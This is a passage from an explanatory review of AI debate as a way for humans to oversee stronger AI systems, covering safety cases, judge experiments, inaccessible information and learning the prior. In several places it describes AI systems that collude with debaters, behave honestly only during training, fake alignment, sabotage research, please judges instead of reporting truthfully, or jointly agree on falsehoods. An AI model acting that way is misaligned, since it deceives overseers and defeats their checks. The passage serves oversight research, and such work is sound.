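The second claim compares the debate with the full computation it stands in for, in which people judge every leaf. Even that computation could accept a false claim if a word changes meaning between branches, much as "the iceberg" did in the physics debates. Each leaf may be true under the meaning the word has there, and judges who see only leaves would not notice the change. Prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination, which can expose this trick.

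In this safety case, the judge is an AI model that simulates human judgment, so the developer must also show that the simulator does not misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues think tests could show that the simulator is incapable of such deception, since it does not need to be more capable than a person.

The third claim depends on training that continues while the agent is in use. The developers use debate to evaluate every action the agent takes, and they retrain it at regular intervals. Otherwise the agent could behave honestly in training and stop once training ended. The final paper gets a stricter check. A copy of the model, trained further to assess papers, debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. But a paper that exploits a misconception shared by all the judges could pass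 every time. Buhl and colleagues also note that this check could miss a paper that is true but subtly misleading.

### How many errors are acceptable?

Since nobody can tell where the reward signal fails, the fourth claim has to hold even if the remaining errors are the worst possible ones. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and is wrong 1% of the time, the developer has to assume that a hostile planner chose those 100 wrong actions to work together, and show that they still could not do serious harm. This is why the agent works offline and the developer keeps resetting the datacentre.

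Buhl and colleagues call such a setting low-stakes, a term from Christiano. It means that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before the next round of training corrects the model. If one decision can cost at most r, and the developer retrains after every k decisions, then with a perfect training objective the total loss over T decisions can be kept to at most a constant multiple of

> r × k × √T

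compared with an aligned system. Going from 100 decisions to 10,000 would multiply this limit by 10, so the average loss per decision would fall to a tenth.

The formula is not enough if a single error could be catastrophic, because a model that answers 99.9% of questions correctly could still lie in the few cases that matter most. Buhl and colleagues say that a developer in such high-stakes settings would need guarantees against a model that only pretends to be aligned during training, which would be much harder to provide.

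### What a thoughtful person would conclude

Even perfect training would reward debaters for saying what judges accept. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, raised a related objection in his 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He was responding to the argument that debate solves alignment because it makes models truthful, and a truthful model will tell us the right thing to do if we ask.

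Michael thinks this argument overextends the modest claim that oversight can reach a thoughtful person's conclusions. In his view, reaching those conclusions does not show what a model's user wants. A judge can check whether the model followed an instruction, but cannot see what the user wanted but did not say. If users judge the debates themselves, they will care about different things, so no single debater will be able to identify which arguments matter to all of them. Users may also be wrong about what they want, or a model may have manipulated them into wanting it.

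The objection is less serious for factual questions. Michael expects that people can agree on reasonable general standards for judging whether something is true, and Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgments from their safety case. But thoughtful people can share a misconception, and debaters may then learn that correcting the judge doesn't help them win.

### Do stronger debaters make judges more accurate?

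Training takes a very large number of verdicts, so experimenters have nearly always used AI judges. In his talk, Michael described a 2024 experiment in which he, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a Llama model to debate against itself. They also trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. No other method they tried had a significant effect of this kind.

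The better judge matters because, according to Michael, the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' study believed lone consultants about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it should.

This evidence is encouraging, but it is about the judge. Michael said that researchers can now make the supervisor more accurate, whereas the aim is to make the trained model more accurate. When both answers in a debate are wrong, one side still wins, and it is unclear how to choose between them so that the model becomes more accurate.

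Other experiments have tested how well debate lets a weak judge oversee a stronger system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, compared four games, including debate and a game about hidden flaws in code. They gave the players Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports their finding that, for the same gap in ratings, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. A protocol that works with today's models may therefore fail with later ones if the judge doesn't improve too.

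Michael mentioned work at Google DeepMind in which debate did not help. A weaker AI model judged the debates, which were about exam questions with no source text to quote from.

### Debate as a source of rewards

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined whether the judge's verdicts would make good rewards, which debate training depends on. One model, the proposer, writes an answer and defends it. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then labels the answer correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. Neither condition forces a model to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong, which makes consultancy a fairer baseline here than in most of the experiments with human judges.

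The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to infer a rule from coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A computer can check the answers to both. The judge could see the problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see how often it had checked the claims for itself:

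| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked claims: consultancy | Judge checked claims: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
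| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first result depends partly on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt raised the Qwen judge's score with consultancy and reduced debate's advantage from 14.0 to 7.3 points. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so extra computing does not explain debate's advantage there.

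In the three pairs where debate worked, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge or slightly worse, so it could add little to the judge's own assessment. In all five pairs, the debater could solve more problems than the judge and was better at checking answers than at producing them. A developer therefore can't assume that debate will help just because the debaters are stronger.

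### A failure to check

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe two of these debates in detail. In the first, a program had to build a tree, a branching network of points, so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given number, s. The proposer's program rejected the task as impossible only if s was smaller than the number of points, n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found no problem and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. With three points, the sum must be at least five, but the program would accept a sum of three. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

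In the second debate, the program gave the right answer for every input except zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote out a table that seemed to check the objection, but the table relied on a special rule for zero that wasn't in the program. The judge confidently rejected the objection, which it could have confirmed by reading a few lines of code.

The judge in the second case had everything the theory requires, including a true objection to a small claim that it could check directly, but it failed because it did not check the claim. Elasky and colleagues say that judges like this one treat the critic's objection as testimony to summarise. Human judges can make the same mistake, as some did in the story experiments when they overlooked a clear argument from the honest side.

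Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while its rejection rate for right answers stayed roughly the same. This matters for training because it increases the reward for being right. Suppose a judge approves 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Answering correctly then raises a model's chance of approval by 45 percentage points. If debate lowers the approval rate for wrong answers to 32%, that difference grows to 53 points.

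But these rates come from models that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. Once training starts, a model will produce more of the wrong answers the judge still approves, as Wen and colleagues' models did with human evaluators. The debate experiment therefore cannot show whether a critic would learn to expose such answers as fast as the proposer learned to produce them.

In pilot debates about mathematics, a critic could also refute a model's reasoning without showing that its answer was wrong. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, but models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, even on recent olympiad problems that Elasky and colleagues had collected to rule out memorised solutions. Elasky and colleagues suggest marking each step against a rubric, so that the verdict depends on claims the critic can dispute.

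### One critique instead of a debate

The critic's first message accounted for nearly all the improvement. In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases when the researchers removed the later rebuttals. This result fits Irving's remark to 80,000 Hours that adversarial reasoning between current models breaks down after a few turns. It could also mean these tasks needed only one good objection.

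In either case, the experiment provides little evidence about recursive debate, whose theoretical advantage comes from many exchanges. Elasky and colleagues do not settle whether rebuttals would become useful if models trained on them. For current models that only need to label answers, they recommend asking for one independent critique, which uses less compute. They also advise developers to first test, on questions with known answers, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

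### Letting the debaters change their minds

A critic doesn't help a judge who can't follow the dispute at all. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that the models settle as much of the dispute as they can between themselves. Two models start with different answers, one of which is correct. In each round, they look for the crux, the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. Once they agree or run out of rounds, a weaker model reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

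On three sets of expert-level exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with standard debate, where each model had to defend its first answer to the end. Judges chose between one right and one wrong answer, so 49.2% is about chance. The largest gain in any condition was 27.5 points.

A simple calculation explains how collaboration can help a weak judge. Let T be the share of exchanges that end with both models on the true answer, F the share that end with both on the false one, and D the share that end in disagreement. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer and guesses when the models disagree, its accuracy is

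> T + D/2.

In standard debate the models never agree, so D is 1 and the judge is right 50% of the time. Since T, F and D add up to 1, collaboration does better whenever T is larger than F. For example, if the models agree on the true answer in 45% of exchanges, agree on the false answer in 25% and disagree in 30%, the judge is right 60% of the time.

So the method works if the models are more likely to persuade each other of the truth than of a falsehood. Competent models that are trying to be right may well meet this condition, but debate was meant for models that may not be trying. Two copies of a dishonest model could agree on a false answer, and a judge who trusts agreement would accept it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions, and say that both methods are vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. Training on these verdicts could worsen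 the problem, because it would reward the models for agreeing on anything the judge accepts.

The comparison still shows a weakness of debate. When neither model may concede, the judge has to settle every dispute, including those the models could have settled correctly without help. The proposer-critic format avoids this in part because the critic may agree with the proposer.

### Research that may be sabotaged

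Buhl and colleagues' safety case concerns an agent that might sabotage research. In a similar setting, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues asked AI judges to spot sabotaged research code (*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, November 2026). They found that debate helped little or not at all compared with a judge working alone.

Researchers disagree about whether better methods can arrive in time. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a public discussion from August 2026 between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to align superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky said he expects that current human institutions can't solve the problem, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. But Irving does not think the present methods are good enough. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical model, that the oversight methods now in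 use would keep working with superintelligent systems.

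## Can step-by-step debate reach knowledge learned from examples?

Even an honest debater can lose if it knows something but has no argument for it. Suppose an AI system has read a lot of text in a language that few people know, and translates it well. If someone asks why a word means "debt" in a contract, the system may have no better answer than that the word usually means "debt" in similar sentences. This is example-based knowledge, an ability learned from many cases, which its holder may be unable to express as reasons.

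The theorems about debate cover conclusions that follow from leaves a person can judge. For an honest debater to establish a piece of example-based knowledge, four conditions must hold:

1. Some tree of sub-claims under the conclusion ends in leaves that a person can judge.
2. The judge accepts an aggregator that leads from those leaves back to the conclusion.
3. The AI can correctly answer the sub-claims itself, which is the provability condition.
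4. The argument is stable enough for a few rulings to test it.

If one of these fails, a cautious judge can still refuse to accept false claims, but true claims will go unproven too. Training then rewards the AI for giving the answer it can defend, even if it has good grounds to believe a different one.

Shah's version of factored cognition assumes that every question with a correct answer has a suitable tree. In the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski compared this to saying that every problem is in PSPACE. He presumed that Shah meant it as a working definition of "correct answer", not as a claim about all questions. Under that definition, debate can find every correct answer, but only because the definition excludes anything an AI knows without a tree.

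### Inaccessible information

Paul Christiano uses the term "inaccessible information" for knowledge that we cannot reliably get out of a model. In his account, information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things people can check also reports it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict events a day ahead might also predict them correctly a month ahead. Everything else is inaccessible, even if the model uses it all the time. A model that predicts what a person will say next probably represents something about what that person is thinking, but its training doesn't reward describing those thoughts to us.

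*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. A network learns from a few hundred days of observations to predict the positions of the planets many days ahead. A debate about where Mars will be in 30 days would not reach a claim the judge could check directly until the 30 days had passed. The laws of motion and gravity would provide a short, convincing argument, but the network has never had to state a law, and its opponent doesn't know the laws either.

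Christiano worries more about intuitions than about scientific theories, which are usually simple. A programmer may feel sure that some code will be hard to maintain, but have little evidence for this except that such feelings have usually been right. A large model might have a lot of knowledge in this form.

He also describes how training could go wrong. Developers can't reward correct answers to questions they can't check, so they may reward plausible, consistent answers instead. A model can produce these by reporting what it knows or by working out which answer will most please the person training it. The second method may be easier to learn, because the model doesn't need to develop a way of putting its knowledge into words. In a debate, unless the opponent can show the judge some difference between an honest answer and a pleasing one, the rewards favour pleasing the judge at least as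 much as honest reporting.

Christiano therefore doubts that debate could be a complete solution. Doing without inaccessible information would also put a developer at a disadvantage. He compares such a developer to a company that decides everything by testing quantities it can easily measure, and so lets its code deteriorate and loses its customers' goodwill. A developer who used only what a debate could establish might fall behind one whose AI acted on everything it had learned.

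### Ten thousand passages

Suppose the disputed word in the contract means either "debt" or "promise" and also occurs in 10,000 other passages. Of these, 5,400 favour "debt" and 4,600 favour "promise". Alice argues for "debt", which is right, and Bob argues for "promise". Each shows the judge its best twenty passages. The judge, who cannot read the language, sees twenty passages on each side and declares a tie.

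Even if the judge learned to read the language perfectly, they would see the same tie, because Alice has 5,400 passages to choose from and Bob has 4,600, so both can find twenty good ones. They could do so even if the true count were 9,980 to 20.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed this kind of contest with a model they call feature debate. A long list of features describes the world, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters know all the features and take turns revealing one. They have no reason to lie, because the opponent can point out a lie and the judge can check it. The judge draws the right conclusion from whatever the debaters reveal, but will hear only a fixed number of features. Each debater loses points for the distance between its answer and the judge's final belief, and gains points for the opponent's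 distance.

If the features are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by some factor. Both debaters show their strongest evidence first, and the judge's error is the difference between what the two sides have left unshown. In the example, Alice has 5,380 unshown passages and Bob has 4,580, a difference of 800. Suppose each passage shifts the odds by only 1%. Then the full set favours "debt" by 1.01<sup>800</sup>, or about 2,900 to 1, while the judge still thinks the odds are even. (If the passages come from a few authors with their own habits, they aren't independent, and the true odds could be much closer to even.)

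The result can be worse than a tie if some passages are more striking than others. Suppose each of Bob's best twenty passages doubles the odds of "promise", each of Alice's best twenty raises the odds of "debt" by half, and each of the rest shifts the odds by 1%, as before. From those forty passages, the judge will favour "promise" by about 315 to 1, although all 10,000 together favour "debt" by about 9 to 1.

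Under these rules, debaters also do better by hiding what they know. In the version where every passage counts for 1%, the judge always ends at 50%. If Alice gives her honest estimate of 99.97% and Bob says 50%, she loses about half a point. In the only equilibrium, both say 50%.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple way to detect debates that fail to track the truth, by reversing the speaking order and seeing whether the result changes. That check would miss this failure because, with independent evidence, each side shows the same passages whoever goes first, so the judge reaches the same wrong belief.

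More rounds help, but the number needed can be very large. Kovařík and Carey prove that N rounds are enough for any question that depends on at most N features. If the question depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible. For example, if a claim is true only when all N + 1 features hold, the honest debater runs out of turns before revealing them all, and the opponent talks about something else.

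They get a better result when the first few features matter most. In another version of the model, each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature, much as someone might learn which city a person lives in but not the address. If the first feature accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on, then N rounds reduce the error to at most

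> L / 2<sup>⌊√N⌋</sup>,

where L is the most the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. A hundred rounds would bring the error below a thousandth of L. But the passages in the corpus count equally, so a judge who has seen 40 of them has seen 0.4% of the evidence.

### A listener who hears two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how a listener with little time should set the rules of a debate. In their example, five aspects of a question each support one side or the other, which gives 32 possible combinations. The listener wants to choose the side that most aspects support but can hear only two arguments. Both debaters know which side each aspect supports, and they can cite only aspects that really support their own.

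| Rule | States in which the listener is wrong |
|---|---|
| One side speaks, and any two arguments win | 10 |
| Both sides give one argument at the same time | 5 (on average) |
| One side speaks, and wins with two arguments from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or with both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| One side gives an argument and the other replies | 3 |

The first rule fails whenever exactly two aspects support the speaker, which happens in ten states. The other figures are the lowest possible for each format. The best rule treats equally strong arguments differently. For example, if the first debater cites aspect 1, the second wins only by citing aspect 2. Any other reply counts as an admission that aspect 2 also supports the first debater, so the listener learns about an aspect that nobody has mentioned.

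People seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent had just shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students had time to cite only one city where it had improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. The nearest city is no better as evidence, but citing a distant one suggests that education had not improved in the nearest.

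Three errors in 32 is still an error rate of 9%. Glazer and Rubinstein mention another procedure that makes no errors, but it requires debaters to do more than cite evidence for their own side. One debater lists three aspects that it claims are in its favor, and the other wins if it can show that one of them is not. The listener sees proof of at most one aspect.

This procedure solves the selection problem in the 10,000 passages. Alice lists 5,001 passages that she says favour "debt", and Bob wins if he can show that one of them favours "promise". She has 5,400 to choose from, so her list can be entirely true, and she can leave out up to 399 passages that the judge might misread. If only 4,600 passages favoured "debt", at least 401 entries on her list would be false, and Bob could pick any of them. The judge reads only one passage, while a judge working alone from a random sample would need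 to read nearly 800 to have a 99% chance of finding the right majority.

The difference is that debaters in a feature debate can only reveal evidence, whereas here Alice makes a claim about the whole set and Bob can prove it wrong. Kovařík and Carey expect such high-level claims to be critical to the success of debate. Doubly-efficient debate is similar in that Alice writes out her full case and Bob points out one fault in it.

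### A judge who cannot read a single passage

Now suppose the debaters use the list, but the judge still can't read the language. Bob challenges passage 212. Alice says it means "she repaid the debt in spring", and Bob says it means "she kept the promise until spring". They now disagree about the verb as well, so the debate moves to whether it means "repay" or "keep". The verb appears in thousands of passages too, and each contains other words the debaters can dispute. As long as both sides may translate every word as they like, the debate never reaches a leaf.

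| | Each side shows its best twenty | Alice lists 5,001 and Bob challenges one |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can read a passage | Tie, although "debt" is right | "Debt" wins |
| The judge cannot read any | The judge cannot tell whether the forty passages are genuine evidence | The judge has to guess about the challenged passage |

Fixing only one of these problems is not enough, because the debate still fails if the judge cannot read or if the rules let each side pick its own twenty examples.

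The judge doesn't need to learn the whole language, though. A trusted bilingual speaker could rule on passage 212. If the judge accepts a dictionary for every word except the disputed one, the debate ends after one split. A document in two languages or a captioned picture could also provide a starting point. Debate's ability to reach this kind of knowledge depends on whether the language connects somewhere to things the judge can check.

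### Five kinds of knowledge

Other kinds of example-based knowledge fail in different places. The answers below are judgments, not measurements.

| Knowledge | Does a human-checkable argument exist? | Can the AI produce it? | Is it stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation learned from a corpus | Yes, if someone the judge trusts can read single passages | Only if it can search the corpus and judge each passage | Usually, because no passage matters much |
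| Trained perception or diagnosis | Often not, because nobody knows how the details add up | Only for features that people can recognise | Depends on how many features the verdict rests on |
| Judgment of a Go position | Yes, the full tree of possible games | One game at a time | No, because one strong reply can refute it |
| Mathematical estimate without proof | For each consideration, but not for the claim that none is missing | Usually | No, because a new consideration can overturn it |
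| The model's own workings | For each calculation, but seldom for what it means | Doubtful | Unknown |

**Translation.** Stability depends on how one-sided the evidence is. With 5,400 passages in favour, 400 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 5,400/400, or 13.5. If Alice falsely claimed this result, 60 random checks of the passages she counted for "debt" would expose her about 99% of the time. With 9,000 in favour, ρ would be only 2.25. But the AI may no longer have the passages. Training adjusts a model's weights without keeping an index of the sentences that adjusted them, so a model that translates the contract correctly may be unable to identify the passages it learned from.

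Kovařík and Carey describe a debate about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, where the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. They narrow the dispute until it depends on the colour of one pixel. This works because people know what ears and collars look like, so they can tell what the pixel's colour implies.

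Suppose a model detects a disease from a pattern in scans that no doctor has noticed. The judge can check any pixel but doesn't know which pixels should count as evidence of the disease, and so can't combine these checks into a diagnosis. The debaters could instead split the model's computation into single additions and multiplications, each of which the judge can easily check. That would prove that the model's output for this scan is "disease", but not that the patient is ill. The reason to believe the output is the model's record with earlier patients, which isn't part of any chain of reasoning about this scan.

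When two programs play out a Go position, the final score serves as the leaf, and it can show that a move was good even if experts would have rejected it on sight. Kovařík and Carey note that some of AlphaGo's moves looked strange or wrong to experts, so developers could not have trained it by rewarding the moves that people approved of.

The full argument is extremely fragile. If a move leaves the opponent 200 legal replies, the claim that it wins requires 200 sub-claims to hold, so ρ is 200 at that split alone. Random checks would be hopeless, but a debate about Go works because a strong opponent knows where to look for the refutation. Irving, who has solved the board game Pentago by computer, told 80,000 Hours that board games usually have a layer of structure that players can grasp by intuition, and beneath it a huge amount of essentially random calculation that nobody can see without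 doing it. He trained small and medium-sized neural networks to predict the results of Pentago openings, and they did worse than he had expected. If the outcome of a position depends on that lower layer, two strong players may both miss the refutation, and the game between them is only weak evidence about who should have won.

**Mathematical estimates.** About one in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime. If a number is odd, its chance of being prime rises to about one in 345. If it is not divisible by 3 either, the chance is about one in 230. If someone then notices that it is divisible by 7, the chance falls to zero. This is a heuristic argument, a reasoned estimate that falls short of proof and that further considerations can overturn. A fast test can determine whether a number is prime, but there is no such test for most unproved conjectures.

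An AI can produce many of these considerations, and the judge can check each one, but nobody can check that none is missing. Debate helps here because the opponent gains by finding a missing consideration, but two copies of a model may overlook the same one. The estimate may also never settle. Kovařík and Carey give the example of a question whose answer depends on whether the number of features with a certain property is odd or even, so each new one reverses the answer. If the judge also expects such features to be rare, each new one swings the judge from near-certainty on one side to near-certainty on the other, and whoever speaks last wins.

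Irving said that a model will sometimes guess an answer and then, if someone asks why it is true, write a convincing rationalisation. He compared this to ducking under a branch on a hike. He remembers seeing the branch and then ducking, but he thinks several reflexes fired in some order and his brain made them into a story afterwards.

This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to know why the model chose "debt". The computer can record every calculation, so the leaves exist, but there is no agreed rule for getting from billions of multiplications to a reason. A second copy of the model has no better access to them than the first. Some claims about the model's reasons are simple to test. If Alice says she relied on a legal term earlier in the contract, the developer can delete the term and see whether her answer changes. If it does, the term mattered, though it may not be the only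 thing that did.

### Can experts unpack their intuitions?

One reply is that people can explain far more of their expertise than they first think. A doctor who says a patient "looks ill" can, after enough questions, mention the patient's colour, breathing and posture. AI debaters can keep answering questions for longer than a doctor would, so they might be able to explain almost anything.

AlphaGo offers some evidence that step-by-step debate can draw on learned intuition. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues had once thought AI could not rely much on explicit reasoning, because it would be too slow. But AlphaGo uses learned intuition to guide an explicit search through possible moves, and this combination produced the strongest Go player in the world. A debater could likewise use intuition to choose which sub-claim to pursue and state only the steps that the judge needs to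 check.

For most questions, it also doesn't matter whether the reasons came before the answer. A mathematician who guesses a theorem and finds the proof a year later has still proved it. Irving's point about rationalisation is an objection only when the question is about the model's own workings, or when nobody checks the reasons. The reasons need checking because a model that gives the wrong meaning for the word, "promise", may explain its answer as fluently as one that gives the right meaning, "debt".

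The reply works well for some of the cases above and badly for others. The planetary network's knowledge would break down into a few laws, if anyone could find them. The translator's knowledge breaks down into thousands of passages, which a debate can handle if the judge has some way to read one. The diagnosis from an unfamiliar pattern breaks down into arithmetic, and more steps only produce more arithmetic. Allowing enough steps solves the problem of an argument that is too long, but it doesn't supply a leaf or an aggregator where none exists.

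Unpacking can also expose a weak point hidden in the intuition. The UK AI Security Institute expects most computations in practice to have at least one unstable point. In its example, a debater first elaborates on the problem and then presents many pieces of evidence, so a mistake in the elaboration ruins everything after it. The argument from the 10,000 passages has such a point, because it depends on the contract using the word as other texts do. If lawyers give the word a special meaning, the way most of the passages use it is irrelevant.

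One such premise makes the argument only slightly less stable. The conclusion now requires both the premise and the majority, which raises ρ from 13.5 to 14.5. Each further premise of this kind adds 1, so an intuition that breaks down into a hundred of them would have a ρ above 100.

Experiments could measure how much expertise step-by-step arguments can convey. The institute describes a method called sandwiching, which tests whether a person working with a model can match someone with more expertise. To apply it here, researchers could choose a skill where experts are right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and ask experts to argue both sides to novices. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so if the novices were right 75% of the time, the arguments would have conveyed 25 of the experts' 40 percentage points of advantage over guessing, or about 63%.

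The choice of skill could easily bias the result. The institute warns that alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks people can easily oversee, so testing on those tasks may hide the methods' failures. Researchers who picked skills that experts already teach from textbooks would probably find that unpacking works. Translation would be a harder test, because bilingual readers could provide the correct answers while the judges didn't know the language. Some judges could have a dictionary, and others only the debaters' claims. If longer debates helped only the judges with dictionaries, the obstacle would be the lack of leaves, not the number of steps.

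## How might a debate check knowledge that has no step-by-step argument?

A translator who cannot say why a word means "debt" may still be right, and someone who doubts the translation can check it without asking for reasons. The doubter could look at the texts the translator learned from, ask for a dictionary that fits those texts, ask for a rough estimate that a rival may try to overturn, or find out how often the translator has been right before. Researchers have proposed a version of each check for AI systems. All of them still need a person to judge something, and they stop working where nobody can.

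### Sampling from the evidence

In the example of the 10,000 passages, Alice counts 5,400 in favour of "debt". Her argument's ρ, which measures how easily errors can overturn it, is therefore 13.5. Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob draws one of those 5,400 at random. If "debt" does not have a majority, a single draw has at least a 1 in 13.5 chance of exposing her.

The debate is about the passages, so it doesn't matter how the model knows what the word means. The model can use its intuition to find and sort the passages. It doesn't need to remember the texts it learned from, as long as it can search a suitable collection during the debate.

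The judge, or a bilingual reader the judge trusts, has to rule on every passage that Bob draws. Sixty draws are enough if the reader is never wrong. If the reader misreads a random 5% of passages, an honest Alice will fail 5% of draws and a lying one at least 11.7%. Telling the two apart with 99% reliability then takes about 350 draws. More draws won't help if the reader always misunderstands the same idiom.

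The judge also has to accept that counting these passages settles the question. Suppose the debaters agree that the word's use in other contracts matters more, and count each contract passage as much as 20 other passages. If 150 of 200 contract passages favour "debt", and the unweighted totals are still 5,400 and 4,600, ρ falls to about 6.1. Bob should then be 20 times as likely to draw any given contract passage as any other passage. But Alice might have proposed the factor of 20 because it suits her, and drawing passages could not show that it is wrong.

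Sampling fails when a disease appears in scans as a pattern no doctor has noticed, because nobody can say whether a given patch of pixels counts for or against the diagnosis.

### Writing the hypotheses down

In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) suggested a way round the problem of inaccessible information, which he had described a month earlier. He proposed combining human priors with a computer's ability to go through billions of examples. A prior is a judgment of how plausible a hypothesis is before anyone looks at the data. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains the method with photographs of dogs.

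Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A network trained on them could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any picture with a white lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labels equally well, but the second fails when a husky stands on grass. Even people who have never heard of huskies would find the first rule far more believable.

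The method uses this judgment as follows:

1. An AI writes down a set of hypotheses, Z, in words.
2. People judge how plausible Z is, without looking at the data.
3. People take Z as given and say how likely it makes each known label y for its case x. They look at one case at a time.
4. A computer searches for the Z that gives the highest value of

> log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over all the labelled cases.

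5. People use the winning Z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

Since people could not make billions of judgments, models learn to predict what they would say in steps 2 and 3 as well.

The formula combines how plausible a hypothesis is with how well it fits the data. If people think the wolf-like description is 10,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, and both fit equally well, the description scores higher. But a hypothesis that starts 10,000 times less plausible than its rival can still score higher if it makes each of 1,000 known labels 1% more likely, because 1.01<sup>1,000</sup> is about 21,000. So people don't need to guess the right answer in advance, because the data can outweigh their initial judgments.

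In ordinary training, the network extends what it has learned to new cases, and nobody knows how it will do so. Here people do this instead, by applying Z to the new questions. The network only has to imitate their answers on more questions from the same pool.

For the foreign language, Z could be a dictionary and a grammar. A judge who cannot read the language could test the dictionary on passages that already have trusted translations, then use it to look up the contract's disputed word. For the network that predicts where Mars will be, the best Z would be the laws of motion and gravity. Those laws fit on one page, and if the search found them, they would give the debaters the argument they lacked.

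Finding a good Z may be very hard. Christiano points out that developers will use the method only if this search is nearly as easy as training a network directly. It looks harder, because text can't be improved by the small numerical adjustments that make network training efficient. He suggests having people propose and revise hypotheses, then training a model to do the same.

### A library too large to judge

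A few pages of hypotheses cannot hold everything a large model has learned. Christiano imagined a Z perhaps trillions of words long, which another model would produce piece by piece on request. Two AI systems would debate what to predict about a case, assuming that everything in Z is true. They could quote short extracts, and the judge would not have to understand the rest.

This could work for a single prediction, because only a few dictionary entries are relevant to any one sentence. Judging the plausibility of the whole library is much harder, as *notes on learning the prior* (2022) explains. Suppose the library contains 1,000 statements and the judge thinks each is 99% likely to be true. If the statements are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99%. To know which figure is closer, the judge would need to know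 how the statements depend on one another, but a person can think about only a few of them at a time.

A dishonest debater could exploit this. The following example, adapted from one in the same post, uses a roll of a four-sided die:

| Statement | Consistent set | Contradictory set |
|---|---|---|
| A | The roll is 1 or 2 | The roll is 1 or 2 |
| B | The roll is 1 or 3 | The roll is 1 or 3 |
| C | The roll is 1 or 4 | The roll is 2 or 3 |
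| Chance that any one statement is true | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that any two are both true | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that all three are true | 25% | 0% |

A judge who examined the statements one at a time and in pairs could not tell the two sets apart. A debater defending the contradictory set could answer every question about pairs truthfully and still persuade the judge that the whole set was plausible. An opponent could expose the contradiction by asking about all three statements at once. But in larger sets, some contradictions can appear only when someone considers hundreds of statements together.

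Dividing the library into small groups of related statements and judging each group separately doesn't solve the problem either. The post describes an example of Irving's in which a model makes tiny changes of wording to get from "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" to a sentence about ripe tomatoes. Each sentence is so closely related to its neighbours that there is no natural place to divide the series, even though the first and last sentences are unrelated.

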